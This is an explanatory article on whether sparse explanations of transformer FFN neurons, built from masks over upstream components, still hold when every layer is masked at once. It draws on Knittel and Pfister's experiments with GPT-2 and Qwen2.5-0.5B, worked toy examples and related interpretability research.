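# Do sparse explanations of language model neurons hold when every layer is masked at once?

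## What a sparse explanation of a neuron claims, and two ways to test it

A sparse explanation of a neuron in a language model is the causal claim that a short list of the model's earlier components determines how active the neuron becomes, and that fixing all its other inputs at their average values would have little effect on it. Such explanations matter to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, because a person can read and check a short list. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, tested the claim first on one neuron at a time and then on every neuron in every layer together. The second test is much harder to pass because of how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes information from layer to layer.

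### What a neuron reads and writes

A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The feedforward block, FFN for short (many papers write MLP), then works on each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one adds its result to what is already there:

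stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + FFN output

The vector that builds up in this way is the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a running sum of the outputs of all components so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of looking at transformers and treats the stream as a communication channel, which carries information between all layers but does no processing of its own.

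An FFN block consists of hundreds or thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of its input weight vector with the stream, which measures how far the stream points in the direction of those weights. A nonlinear function turns the result into the neuron's activation, roughly by letting large positive values through and squashing negative ones towards zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. Each attention output dimension also adds a fixed output vector multiplied by an activation, but that activation is a weighted average of values from several token positions, while an FFN neuron's activation is computed from the stream at the current position only.

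Since the stream is a sum, the input to a neuron splits exactly into one term for each upstream component, meaning each earlier neuron or attention dimension that has written to the stream. Knittel and Pfister write the neuron's pre-activation, its value before the nonlinear function, as

z = [ Σ cₛ (w · uₛ) ] / Z + b

Here cₛ is the activation of component s, uₛ is the vector it writes, w is the target neuron's input weight vector and b is a constant. The sum also includes a term for the embedding. Z is the spread of the stream's entries, which the model uses to normalise the stream before each block. Every earlier component therefore has an implicit direct connection to every later neuron, however many layers lie between them, with strength w · uₛ. Elhage and colleagues call these connections "virtual weights".

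### Many inputs or few

The formula does not keep the list of inputs short. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 3,072 neurons in each FFN block and a stream of 768 dimensions. By the time the stream reaches the last FFN block, about 43,000 components from eleven earlier FFN blocks and twelve attention blocks have written to it. At most 768 directions in that space can all be perpendicular to one another, so the components' output vectors overlap, and a neuron that reads along one of them also picks up a little of many others. The overlap gets worse in deeper models. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one.

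Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is some property of the input, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied the idea in very small networks. Superposition causes interference, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a readout along one feature's direction also picking up overlapping features present in the same input. A feature may also be spread across many neurons. If fifty upstream neurons together carry "French", a later neuron that responds to French has to read all fifty, and it picks up interference as well. One would therefore expect each neuron to depend on many inputs. But the superposition hypothesis is itself unsettled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026)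 points out that neurons responding to several unrelated concepts, the usual evidence for superposition, can also arise without it.

A rough calculation suggests that the small overlaps could matter when added together. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. But if 43,000 components all fired equally strongly in random directions, their stray contributions would add up to about 7.5 times that of one perfectly aligned component. Trained models aren't random, and most of their neurons are nearly inactive on any given token, so the real figure could be far lower.

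Knittel and Pfister put forward the opposite hypothesis, that a small fraction of the upstream components determines what any one FFN neuron does. They grant that the sparsity they went on to find is "somewhat unexpected" if the residual stream is as heavily superposed as people say. They also observe that most dot products between a neuron's input weights and the upstream output vectors are close to zero. This is weak support on its own, because random vectors in 768 dimensions would show the same thing, and only an intervention can settle whether the many small terms add up to anything. Even a small fraction of the components can be a very long list for a human reader, since a tenth of 43,000 is still 4,300 inputs for a single neuron.

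### Masks, ablations and circuits

Testing the hypothesis means removing inputs. A neuron-specific mask lists the upstream components whose real values a given target neuron receives. Each target has its own list, and the share kept is the fraction of upstream components on it. Knittel and Pfister choose the list with a score that favours components whose contribution to the target varies a lot from token to token. A mask cuts connections but leaves the components running, so an upstream neuron missing from one target's list can still feed many other targets.

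Ablation methods differ in the value they substitute for a missing activation. Suppose a component has an activation of 4 on the current token and an average of 3 over a dataset. Zero ablation replaces the 4 with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with 3. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input, often a version of the prompt that the researcher has altered so that the right answer changes.

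Zero ablation, which sets a component's output to 0, can give later layers a stream unlike any in training, because a component that usually stays around 3 might never come near 0 in normal use. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation aggressive enough that more components had to stay in the model to maintain good performance. Mean ablation, which Knittel and Pfister use, removes a component's variation but keeps its average as a constant. A successful mask therefore shows that a few inputs account for the neuron's variation, but not how much the neuron relies on the constant averages of all the others.

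Masks are related to an older idea, the circuit, which is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the common test, which is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much the output changes. The closer the output stays to the full model's, the more faithful the circuit. Arora and colleagues score faithfulness on a scale from 0 (every node ablated) to 1 (the intact model). On subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1.

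Researchers commonly call a set of components sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, and necessary if ablating the set damages the behaviour. When testing necessity, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also ablate a random set of the same size and composition as a control, because removing any components reduces the network's capacity somewhat.

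In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) report an unusually clear case of both properties. In the same Llama model, they found six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Ablating all six changed the predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two probability distributions) of 4.99. When they instead kept the six, along with four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed every other FFN neuron in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. Removing any single one of the six did almost no damage, so a group can be necessary even when none of its members is. Such clear cases are uncommon. The groups they discovered explained even one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of held-out prompts.

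Knittel and Pfister acknowledge that both of their mask tests show only that the retained inputs are sufficient, not that they are necessary. A different list of inputs might have worked as well.

### One neuron at a time, or all of them together

The difference between the two tests is easiest to see in numbers. Take a toy model with one neuron of interest in each of three layers: A, then B, then C. Each has one major input, which its mask keeps, and a crowd of minor inputs, which its mask drops. On the present token the minor inputs to each neuron add up to 4, and their average over the dataset is 3. Leave out normalisation, and let a neuron's activation equal its pre-activation, or zero if that is negative. In the unaltered model:

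- A = 6 (from the embedding) + 4 = 10
- B = 2 × A + 4 − 14 = 10
- C = 2 × B + 4 − 14 = 10

Now apply the masks with mean ablation, so that a 3 replaces each 4.

| Neuron | Unaltered model | Single-neuron test | All-layer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (layer 1) | 10 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| B (layer 2) | 10 | 2 × 10 + 3 − 14 = 9 | 2 × 9 + 3 − 14 = 7 |
| C (layer 3) | 10 | 2 × 10 + 3 − 14 = 9 | 2 × 7 + 3 − 14 = 3 |

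The single-neuron test masks the inputs of one neuron while the rest of the model runs unchanged. When the test masks C's inputs, B still has its true value of 10, so the only error is the 1 that C's mask introduces. All three neurons come within 10% of their real activations, so a researcher would probably call all three explanations good.

The masks are the same in both columns, but the all-layer test masks every neuron during the same forward pass. B therefore receives an incorrect value from A, doubles the deviation and adds a deviation of its own. C does the same with the value from B. The deviations in A, B and C are therefore 1, 3 and 7, and a fourth neuron built on the same pattern would have a value of −5 and be inactive.

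Passing the first test doesn't guarantee passing the second, because the first checks C's short list only against correct inputs and doesn't test how C behaves when B is 7. Knittel and Pfister's single-neuron test has the same limitation, because they don't propagate the intervention through the network and they also take the normalising factor Z from the unaltered run. For the all-layer test, they warn that errors "multiply across depth", and they measure the result by perplexity, which reflects how well the model still predicts text.

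Failure isn't guaranteed either. If the connection strength in the toy is 0.5 instead of 2, and the constant is +1 instead of −14 so that the unaltered activations stay at 10, the all-layer test gives 8.5 for B and 8.25 for C. Activations in further layers would never be more than 2 away from 10. Deviations of opposite sign can also cancel. We have to test a real model to find out which of these cases it resembles.

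The single-neuron test is the right one for someone who only wants to know what drives neuron C. But an account of the whole model links the local explanations: the embedding drives A, A drives B, and B drives C. A reader who follows that chain works out B from the explanation of A, then C from the resulting B, and gets 3 for C where the model has 10. The all-layer test makes the same inferences.

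*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a model has been divided into parts that don't compose, descriptions of the parts can be "locally correct while remaining globally uninformative". It proposes requiring an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct every component it covers, up to some tolerance, and claims that meeting this requirement also recovers the behaviour of the whole. This follows if the reconstruction is exact. With a tolerance, a bound on each part's error gives a useful bound on the whole only if something also limits how much the connections between the parts amplify the error. In the toy example, each masked neuron is within 1 of the original when its inputs are correct, but C still ends up off by 7.

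## How masks are built and how they perform one neuron at a time

Knittel and Pfister wanted a way to choose a neuron's inputs that used little enough compute to run on every neuron in a model. Their method requires no training, only the model's weights and statistics on how much each component's activation varies over ordinary text.

### Scoring the inputs

The method starts by splitting a neuron's pre-activation z into a constant b and one contribution, c (w · u) / Z, for each upstream component. GPT-2's normalisation step, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the stream's entries, divides by Z, then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Knittel and Pfister move the learned amounts into w and b, and subtract the average from each output vector u in advance. Neither change alters the neuron's value. This leaves only the division by Z, which is the same for every contribution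 on a given token.

Training has fixed the dot product w · u, so a component's contribution changes from token to token only through c/Z. Multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, which gives the relevance score, the variance of the component's contribution:

R = (w · u)² × Var(c/Z)

To score well, a component needs both a large dot product with the target's weights and a high variance in c/Z. Suppose component P has a dot product of 0.5 and its c/Z has a standard deviation of 2, so its score is 0.25 × 4 = 1. Component Q has a dot product of 2, but its c/Z has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so it scores 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 and ranks below P. Knittel and Pfister estimate Var(c/Z) once for each component and reuse it for every target. They chose variance over a count of how often a component is active because attention dimensions can vary in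 either direction, and variance treats both directions alike.

The mask keeps the K components with the highest scores. It also always keeps the token embedding and, in GPT-2, the embedding that encodes the token's position. Every other component gets its average activation c̄:

masked z = [ Σ(kept) cₛ (w · uₛ) + Σ(dropped) c̄ₛ (w · uₛ) ] / Z + b

Subtracting this from the true value leaves the error:

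error = [ Σ(dropped) (cₛ − c̄ₛ)(w · uₛ) ] / Z

Dropping a component causes error only on tokens where its activation differs from its average. The score doesn't match this error perfectly. A component whose activation never changes could be dropped without causing error, but it can still be listed because its c/Z varies with Z.

The treatment of Z matters more. The single-neuron test takes Z from the unaltered run, where it depends on everything in the stream, including the components that the mask drops. The short list therefore can't reproduce the neuron's value without Z, an extra number that summarises all the other inputs.

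Holding the normalisation fixed is common practice. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can distort a related calculation. They estimated the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small on the score of the correct next token, first with the normalisation fixed and then with it recomputed after removing the head's output. The two estimates differed by 49% of the average effect. That figure measures the effect of whole attention heads on the model's output, so it doesn't carry over to FFN neurons, but it does make it hard to treat Z as a harmless constant. However, Baroni and colleagues could replace Z with a true constant throughout GPT-2 while raising loss on filtered text by only 0.03 to 0.1. They had to retrain the model a little after each replacement, and replacing every Z at once broke it.

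### What the single-neuron test found

Knittel and Pfister ran the test on every FFN neuron in four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a more recent Alibaba model with 490 million parameters. They estimated variances and averages on part of the training split of MiniPile, a small, varied text collection, and tested the masks on text from its test split.

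They measured the Pearson correlation between a neuron's true and masked pre-activations across tokens, averaged over all neurons in a layer. They also measured the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for telling whether a neuron is "meaningfully active", which they define as an activation above 0.5. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen active case has a higher masked pre-activation than a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

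Correlations were strong and AUROC was high in all five models when the masks kept at least 10% of the upstream components. AUROC was still above 0.9 in most layers when they kept 5%.

A mask with an AUROC of 0.9 can distinguish a neuron's active tokens from its inactive ones fairly well and still get the neuron's actual value quite wrong. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) found that most neurons in GPT-2-style models have roughly normally distributed pre-activations. If the true and masked values are jointly normal and the neuron is active on 5% of tokens, an AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, so the masked value accounts for only about half of the variance in the true one. This error matters as soon as other neurons take the masked value as input.

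AUROC can also make a mask look better than it is when activity is rare. Suppose a neuron is active on 500 of 10,000 tokens. A cut-off on its masked pre-activation catches 450 of them but also flags 950 inactive tokens, a tenth of the total inactive. Fewer than one in three flagged tokens is active, yet numbers like these are compatible with an AUROC above 0.95. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, gives a similar case with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. Average precision summarises the share of flagged cases that are correct. It isn't always the better measure, as McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, but someone who uses a mask to explain when a neuron fires would want to know about the false alarms.

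Averaging over neurons can also hide a minority with low correlations. A layer with an average correlation of 0.9 could have 90% of its neurons at 0.97 and the rest at 0.27.

Neurons in the first layer did well even when the masks kept only 1% of components. They have very few upstream components. In GPT-2 Small, only the 768 dimensions of the first attention block come before them, so 1% is about eight components. Knittel and Pfister conclude that the embeddings dominate these neurons, and since the masks never drop the embeddings, the first layer is an easy case.

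Qwen2.5-0.5B was harder to mask faithfully than GPT-2. Its middle layers had notably lower fidelity than its early and late ones, and fidelity varied more between layers than in GPT-2. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar dip in a different measurement. The middle layers of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, tolerated the removal of slightly fewer activations than its first and last layers did. Two models with different training are too few to establish a general pattern.

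The Qwen result also covers only part of each neuron. Qwen uses gated neurons, which compute two dot products with the stream, pass one of them through a nonlinear function (the gate) and multiply the two results. The single-neuron test checks only the gate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a strongly active gated neuron responds roughly to the sum or the difference of its two weight vectors, so the ungated half matters as much as the gate in determining which inputs excite the neuron. Knittel and Pfister masked the inputs to both halves in the all-layer test, where perplexity barely changed when the masks kept a moderate share of inputs.

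### Which inputs the masks keep

To find out what makes the relevance score effective, Knittel and Pfister compared it with three simpler ways of choosing inputs, using the middle layer of each model.

Ranking by the size of the dot product alone did almost as well as the full score in GPT-2 Small, Large and XL. For those models, one could make reasonable lists of components from the weights without running the model on any text. Adding activation statistics visibly improved the results for GPT-2 Medium and Qwen, especially when the masks kept few components. Knittel and Pfister infer that component variances are more unequal in these two models. The variance term hardly changes the ranking when all components vary by similar amounts.

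Ranking components by activation variance alone gives every target neuron the same list, much like pruning the less variable components from the model. This did markedly worse than the full score in every model, which is good evidence that different neurons depend on different inputs and that one shared list can't replace a separate list for each neuron. Random lists did even worse. Keeping a random 25% of components lowered AUROC to between about 0.7 and 0.86, below what well-chosen lists reached in most layers with 5% of components.

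Knittel and Pfister found that when the masks keep 15% of components, the layers just before the target usually supply a disproportionate share. Some layers supply inputs to many later layers. In GPT-2 these are mostly in the upper half of the model, while the lower layers have a more local influence. Qwen's neurons take more of their inputs from attention blocks, particularly in the early and middle layers. In GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL and Qwen, almost no component of the first attention block was kept by any mask.

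Vector length may partly explain the preference for nearby layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains why later layers tend to write longer vectors. If 25 layers have each added an independent vector of length 1, the stream has a length of about √25 = 5, and the next layer has to write a vector of about that length to have a comparable effect on it. Longer output vectors produce larger dot products and therefore higher scores. Nearby layers would still have a real influence in that case, but it needn't reflect any special connection between neighbouring layers.

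### How long a sparse list is

A neuron in the last FFN block of GPT-2 XL comes after 47 FFN blocks with 6,400 neurons each and 48 attention blocks with 1,600 dimensions each. That makes 300,800 + 76,800 = 377,600 upstream components. The same sum for the other models, leaving out embeddings and biases, gives:

| Model | Layers | Stream dimensions | Neurons per FFN block | Components upstream of a last-layer neuron | 10% kept |
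|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 43,008 | 4,301 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 118,784 | 11,878 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 225,280 | 22,528 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 377,600 | 37,760 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 896 | 4,864 | 133,376 | 13,338 |

A mask that keeps 10% of the inputs to a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 XL contains 37,760 components. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 105 hours to look through them. A 1% mask would still contain 3,776. The same percentage also means different numbers of components in different models, since 10% in GPT-2 XL is almost nine times as many as 10% in GPT-2 Small.

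The residual stream in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries, which determine the neuron's pre-activation exactly. The "sparse" list is almost 24 times as long as this complete description of the neuron's input. The list also shows where the input came from, which the 1,600 numbers don't. That is useful, but the list isn't the short, checkable explanation that makes sparsity attractive to people who study these models.

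*sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to train readable replacements for a model's layers in which each unit has few inputs. The post compares the problem to understanding a computer function with ten inputs or with ten thousand, and predicts obvious gains only below about 20 connections per unit.

Knittel and Pfister call their shares upper bounds, and a better method might find shorter lists. In an earlier paper from the same group, *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) tried to rebuild the input weights of neurons in GPT-2 Small by adding up embeddings and upstream output vectors, usually no more than 40. In the middle layers, the sum reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with the true weights for 30–50% of neurons. The method rebuilt a few neurons almost perfectly, including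 one in the second layer that matched the negative of two first-layer neurons with a similarity of 0.91. But a cosine of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the squared length of a weight vector, which suggests that most neurons have no obvious list of a few dozen inputs. This doesn't prove that the lists would fail a masking test, because the missing 91% might lie in directions that the stream seldom uses.

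Knittel and colleagues allowed only unweighted sums, because with free weights, any vector can be built from enough nearly perpendicular ones. That freedom doesn't explain why a mask with 37,760 components succeeds in a 1,600-dimensional space, because the model fixes the weight of every contribution and the mask can only keep or drop it. The poor results of random lists confirm that having many components isn't enough.

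### What the score leaves out

The relevance score rates each component by itself, but the variance of a sum also depends on how its terms move together:

Var(sum) = sum of the variances + sum of the covariances between all pairs

Many small contributions that rise and fall together can therefore have a large joint effect even though each scores low. The LessWrong post on sparsely connected transcoders describes such a long tail of weak connections in ordinary trained stand-ins.

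Suppose a neuron has three large contributions, independent of one another, with variances of 4, 2 and 1, and 100 small ones with a variance of 0.03 each. The mask keeps the three large contributions and drops the small ones. The small contributions are independent of the large ones but may correlate with each other. If each pair of small ones has a correlation of 0.1, its covariance is 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003. Each of the 4,950 pairs counts twice, so together they add 29.7 to the variance of the dropped sum.

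| | Small contributions independent | Each pair correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the kept sum | 7 | 7 |
| Variance of the dropped sum | 3 | 3 + 29.7 = 32.7 |
| Total variance | 10 | 39.7 |
| Correlation of masked and true values | √(7/10) = 0.84 | √(7/39.7) = 0.42 |

The scores are identical in both columns, and the highest-scoring dropped component has less than a thirtieth of the score of the lowest-scoring kept one. Yet the mask goes from fairly good to poor. For a normally distributed neuron that is active on 5% of tokens, the AUROC would fall from about 0.95 to about 0.75. A correlation of 0.1 is small, and we would expect something like it if a feature such as "this text is in French" is spread over many neurons, since they would all be more active in French text.

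The opposite problem can also occur when the contributions of two components always cancel. Both would score highly, although together they have no effect. A mask that kept only one would create an error that dropping both would have avoided.

This trade-off is well known in pruning research. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) compares three common ways to choose which weights to delete from a model. The simplest ranks weights by size and ignores the data. Wanda multiplies the squared weight by the average squared input. This is nearly the same formula as the relevance score, and it also ignores the covariances between inputs. SparseGPT uses the full table of how inputs vary together. For a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 XL, that table would have about 71 billion distinct pairs of components, so ranking components one at a time is an understandable shortcut.

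The shortcut affects which components the mask keeps, but not the measurement of how well the mask works. Knittel and Pfister ran the masks on real text, where the dropped components kept their natural correlations and any joint effect they had lowered the mask's measured performance. The strong results at 10% therefore suggest that the dropped components usually have little combined effect on text like MiniPile. A mask could do much worse than its average on text where a group of dropped components becomes active together, such as text in a language that is rare in MiniPile.

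The results for random lists also suggest that the typical neuron is not driven by many small, correlated contributions. In the correlated example, any 25 of the 100 small contributions would track the sum of all 100 with a correlation of 0.90, because they share so much of their variation. If most neurons worked this way, random lists with a quarter of the components should have done very well. If the contributions were independent, a random quarter would carry about a quarter of the variance, for a correlation of 0.5 and an AUROC of about 0.79 on the same assumptions as before. Knittel and Pfister found AUROCs around that value, from 0.7 to 0.86. This comparison is crude and covers only the middle layers.

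### Does inactivity make the list shorter?

Most neurons are nearly inactive on any given token, and Knittel and Pfister argue that this makes the real number of inputs even smaller. If a mask keeps 10% of the upstream neurons and about 5% of neurons are active, then only about 0.5% are both kept and active. For the last layer of GPT-2 XL, that would be roughly 1,500 of the 300,800 upstream neurons.

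The multiplication is valid only if neurons on the list are no more active than the rest. They probably are more active, because the score is higher for neurons with more variance, and a neuron that never fires has almost none. In the extreme case, all the active neurons would be on the list and the figure would be 5%, or about 15,000 neurons. Activity can be very uneven. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes seven neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that each fire on more than 75% of tokens, counting any activation with an absolute value above 0.1. No FFN neuron comes after that layer, so these seven are not on any list, but earlier layers may also have very active neurons. The 0.5% also leaves out attention dimensions, which have no nonlinear function to push them towards zero. If the mask also keeps a tenth of those, that adds 7,680 inputs.

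Knittel and Pfister have better evidence than the multiplication. They repeated the single-neuron test in the middle layer of each model, but kept only the top 15% of activations in each upstream layer (5% in a stricter version) and set every other upstream neuron to its average inactive value. They compared the results with the target neuron's true activity in the unmodified model. The AUROC curves hardly changed, so the exact values of weakly active inputs seem to matter very little for predicting whether a neuron is active, and the claim holds in that sense.

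However, the saving applies to only one token at a time. A different set of neurons is active on the next token, and explaining the neuron in general still requires the full list. A much shorter list can explain a single behaviour, as with the circuit that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement.

A model also needs some of its weakly active neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues set the smallest FFN activations on each token to zero in every layer and measured accuracy on nine sets of questions. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the models that Knittel and Pfister tested, could lose only 46.5% of its activations before accuracy fell by more than 1%. Larger models tolerated more. Google's Gemma 3 27B could lose 74%, and the version trained to follow instructions could lose 84%, still well short of 95%. Much of the gap probably arises because zero is a harsher replacement than an average inactive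 value, and because accuracy across a whole model is a stricter standard than the on-off state of one neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski had the same difficulty in Gemma 3 4B. When they kept only the most active neurons in a layer and zeroed the others, the model's predictions changed a lot, and the layer's output was further from the original than a constant average would have been. After they applied a trained linear correction to the output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those from transcoders, which are trained to approximate FFN blocks sparsely, but the layer's output was still far from the original.

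## What happens when every neuron is masked at once

Knittel and Pfister first tested neurons one at a time, then applied all the masks together, so that errors carried over from layer to layer. This affected 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 Small and 307,200 in GPT-2 XL. They measured the damage by perplexity on MiniPile's test split. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means better prediction.

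Perplexity barely changed as long as the masks kept a moderate share of the inputs, but it rose at an increasing rate as they kept fewer. This rise began with a larger share of inputs still in place in the larger GPT-2 models than in the smaller ones, and with the largest share in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

### Inherited errors and new ones

A neuron in this test can be wrong for two reasons. Its mask replaces the dropped inputs with averages, as before, and the inputs it keeps may now be wrong as well. Let cₛ be a component's activation in the original model and c′ₛ its activation in the altered one. If Z is the same in both, the deviation in the neuron's pre-activation is

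deviation = [ Σ(kept) (c′ₛ − cₛ)(w · uₛ) − Σ(dropped) (cₛ − c̄ₛ)(w · uₛ) ] / Z

The sum over kept components is the error that reaches the neuron from earlier layers. This sum is always zero in the single-neuron test, because c′ₛ equals cₛ there. The sum over dropped components is the new error from the neuron's own mask.

Masks also stop some errors from spreading. When a mask drops a component, the target neuron receives a fixed average instead, so the component's error can't reach it directly. With 10% of components kept, nine in ten direct connections into a neuron carry no inherited error. The token embedding also helps, because the masks never drop it and no earlier layer can corrupt it. Even a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL receives the correct embedding, although by then it is a small part of the residual stream.

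Knittel and Pfister expect errors to multiply with depth, but they don't report how the deviation changes from layer to layer. The only evidence is the perplexity of the model's final output, which rules out the worst case at moderate shares. If deviations doubled at every layer, as in the toy model with neurons A, B and C, an error of one millionth in the first layer of GPT-2 XL would grow past 100 million by the 48th. Normalisation would keep the numbers smaller, but the model could barely predict text.

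The paper also doesn't specify which run supplies Z in this test. It describes deviations carrying through the whole network, which suggests that Z was recomputed from the altered stream. If Z came from the original model instead, every FFN block received one correct number, which would make the test easier than it looks.

A mask that keeps everything leaves the model unchanged, so the masks cause the entire rise in perplexity. An earlier experiment, described in the LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, lacked this advantage. It applied fixed input masks to learned features in all six layers of Pythia-70M. Those features only approximated the model's activations, so errors built up even with every connection in place. The experiment also took the attention patterns and normalisation from the original model.

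### Three ways to choose the inputs

A small rise in perplexity is hard to interpret on its own, because a model might be redundant enough to tolerate almost any mask. Knittel and Pfister therefore ran the test with three kinds of list from their single-neuron comparisons: targeted lists based on the relevance score, variance lists that rank components by activation variance alone, and random lists.

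Masking only 25% of the incoming connections at random caused "a notable degradation", while targeted lists left perplexity almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the models depend on their FFN inputs and that it matters which ones a mask removes. Random removal would be this harmful if neurons rely on a few strong inputs. A neuron with ten important inputs, for example, has only a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of keeping all ten when a random quarter of its connections is masked. In the all-layer test, nearly all such neurons, in every layer, would lose at least one important input at the same time.

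But a list that keeps 75% of the inputs isn't sparse, and the paper doesn't give figures for the "moderate" shares at which perplexity hardly changes. Beating random lists at 75% shows that the relevance score finds unimportant connections, but not that a tenth of the connections is enough.

The variance lists, which imitate pruning, are a more demanding comparison. If attention still reads the dropped components, as it does with the other kinds of list, the pruning applies only to the FFN neurons' inputs. When targeted lists do better than variance lists of the same length, the advantage comes from matching each list to its neuron.

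Knittel and Pfister expected perplexity to rise as the lists shrank, so they looked for the share at which the rise accelerates and the targeted curve approaches the variance curve. Past that point, choosing inputs separately for each neuron is little better than pruning the same components for every neuron, and the results no longer support the claim that each neuron has its own short list.

The two curves must meet at both ends, because both kinds of list contain everything when 100% is kept and only the embeddings when 0% is kept. In the 0% case, every neuron receives averages for the rest of its inputs. The point where the gap starts to close is therefore more informative than the fact that it closes.

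That location also depends on the quality of the variance lists, which leave out the length of a component's output vector. Suppose one component's activation has a standard deviation of 2 and its output vector has length 0.5, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and an output vector of length 3. A typical swing in the first moves the stream by 1 and a typical swing in the second moves it by 3, yet the variance list ranks the first one higher. A pruning score that multiplied standard deviation by vector length would probably do better. Its curve would lie closer to the targeted one, and the advantage of neuron-specific lists might end at a higher share than the paper reports.

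### Where the targeted lists lose their advantage

The next table shows where Knittel and Pfister place the transition, measured by the share of components kept. The last column converts that share into the number of components listed for a neuron in the last layer, using the counts from the previous section.

| Model | Layers | Share kept at the transition | Components on a last-layer neuron's list |
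|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | between 10% and 5% | 4,301 to 2,150 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | between 10% and 5% | 11,878 to 5,939 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | around 15% | about 33,800 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | around 15% | about 56,600 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | between 25% and 15% | 33,344 to 20,006 |

The lists look better in the single-neuron test at the same shares. At 10%, all five models scored well on that test, but in the all-layer test the targeted lists had already begun to lose their advantage in GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and Qwen. At 5%, most layers still scored well on AUROC, but all five models had reached the transition. Someone who chose list lengths from the single-neuron scores alone would have picked lists too short to work together.

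This is partly because neither single-neuron score measures scale. Suppose a neuron's true pre-activations on three tokens are 1, 2 and 4, and its masked ones are 0.5, 1 and 2. The correlation is 1, and so is the AUROC for any cut-off that separates the three tokens. But a later neuron that takes this one as input would receive a much weaker signal than it should. Masks can easily cause this shrinkage, because removing inputs makes the neuron's pre-activation vary less if those inputs tend to rise and fall with the kept ones.

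The whole gap shouldn't be attributed to compounding errors, though, because the all-layer test also masks hundreds of thousands of neurons where the other test masks one. Their new errors would add up in the stream even if every neuron received correct inputs. An extra experiment could separate the two effects by computing every masked neuron from the original run's correct upstream values, adding up the slightly wrong outputs, and passing only the final sum to the readout that predicts the next token. The rise in perplexity would then come from new errors alone, and any further rise in the full test would come from propagation. Knittel and Pfister don't report such a run, or one that masks only some of the layers.

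The transition is a change in how fast perplexity worsens and how much the neuron-specific lists add. The model doesn't stop working there, and GPT-2 XL with 15% of its connections might still predict text reasonably well.

### Two masked branches in Qwen

Knittel and Pfister attribute Qwen's difficulty to its gated neurons, which multiply a gate by a linear value:

activation = SiLU(w₁ · x) × (w₂ · x)

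Here x is the normalised stream and SiLU is a smooth function that squashes negative values towards zero. The all-layer test masks the inputs to both branches, because a neuron's explanation wouldn't be sparse if its linear branch still received every input.

Multiplying the two branches combines their errors. If the true value of the gate is 2 and that of the linear branch is 3, the true activation is 6. Lowering only the gate by 10% through masking gives 1.8 × 3 = 5.4, which is also 10% too low. Lowering both by 10% gives 1.8 × 2.7 = 4.86, which is 19% too low. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. With independent errors of about 10% in each branch, the typical error in the product is about 14%.

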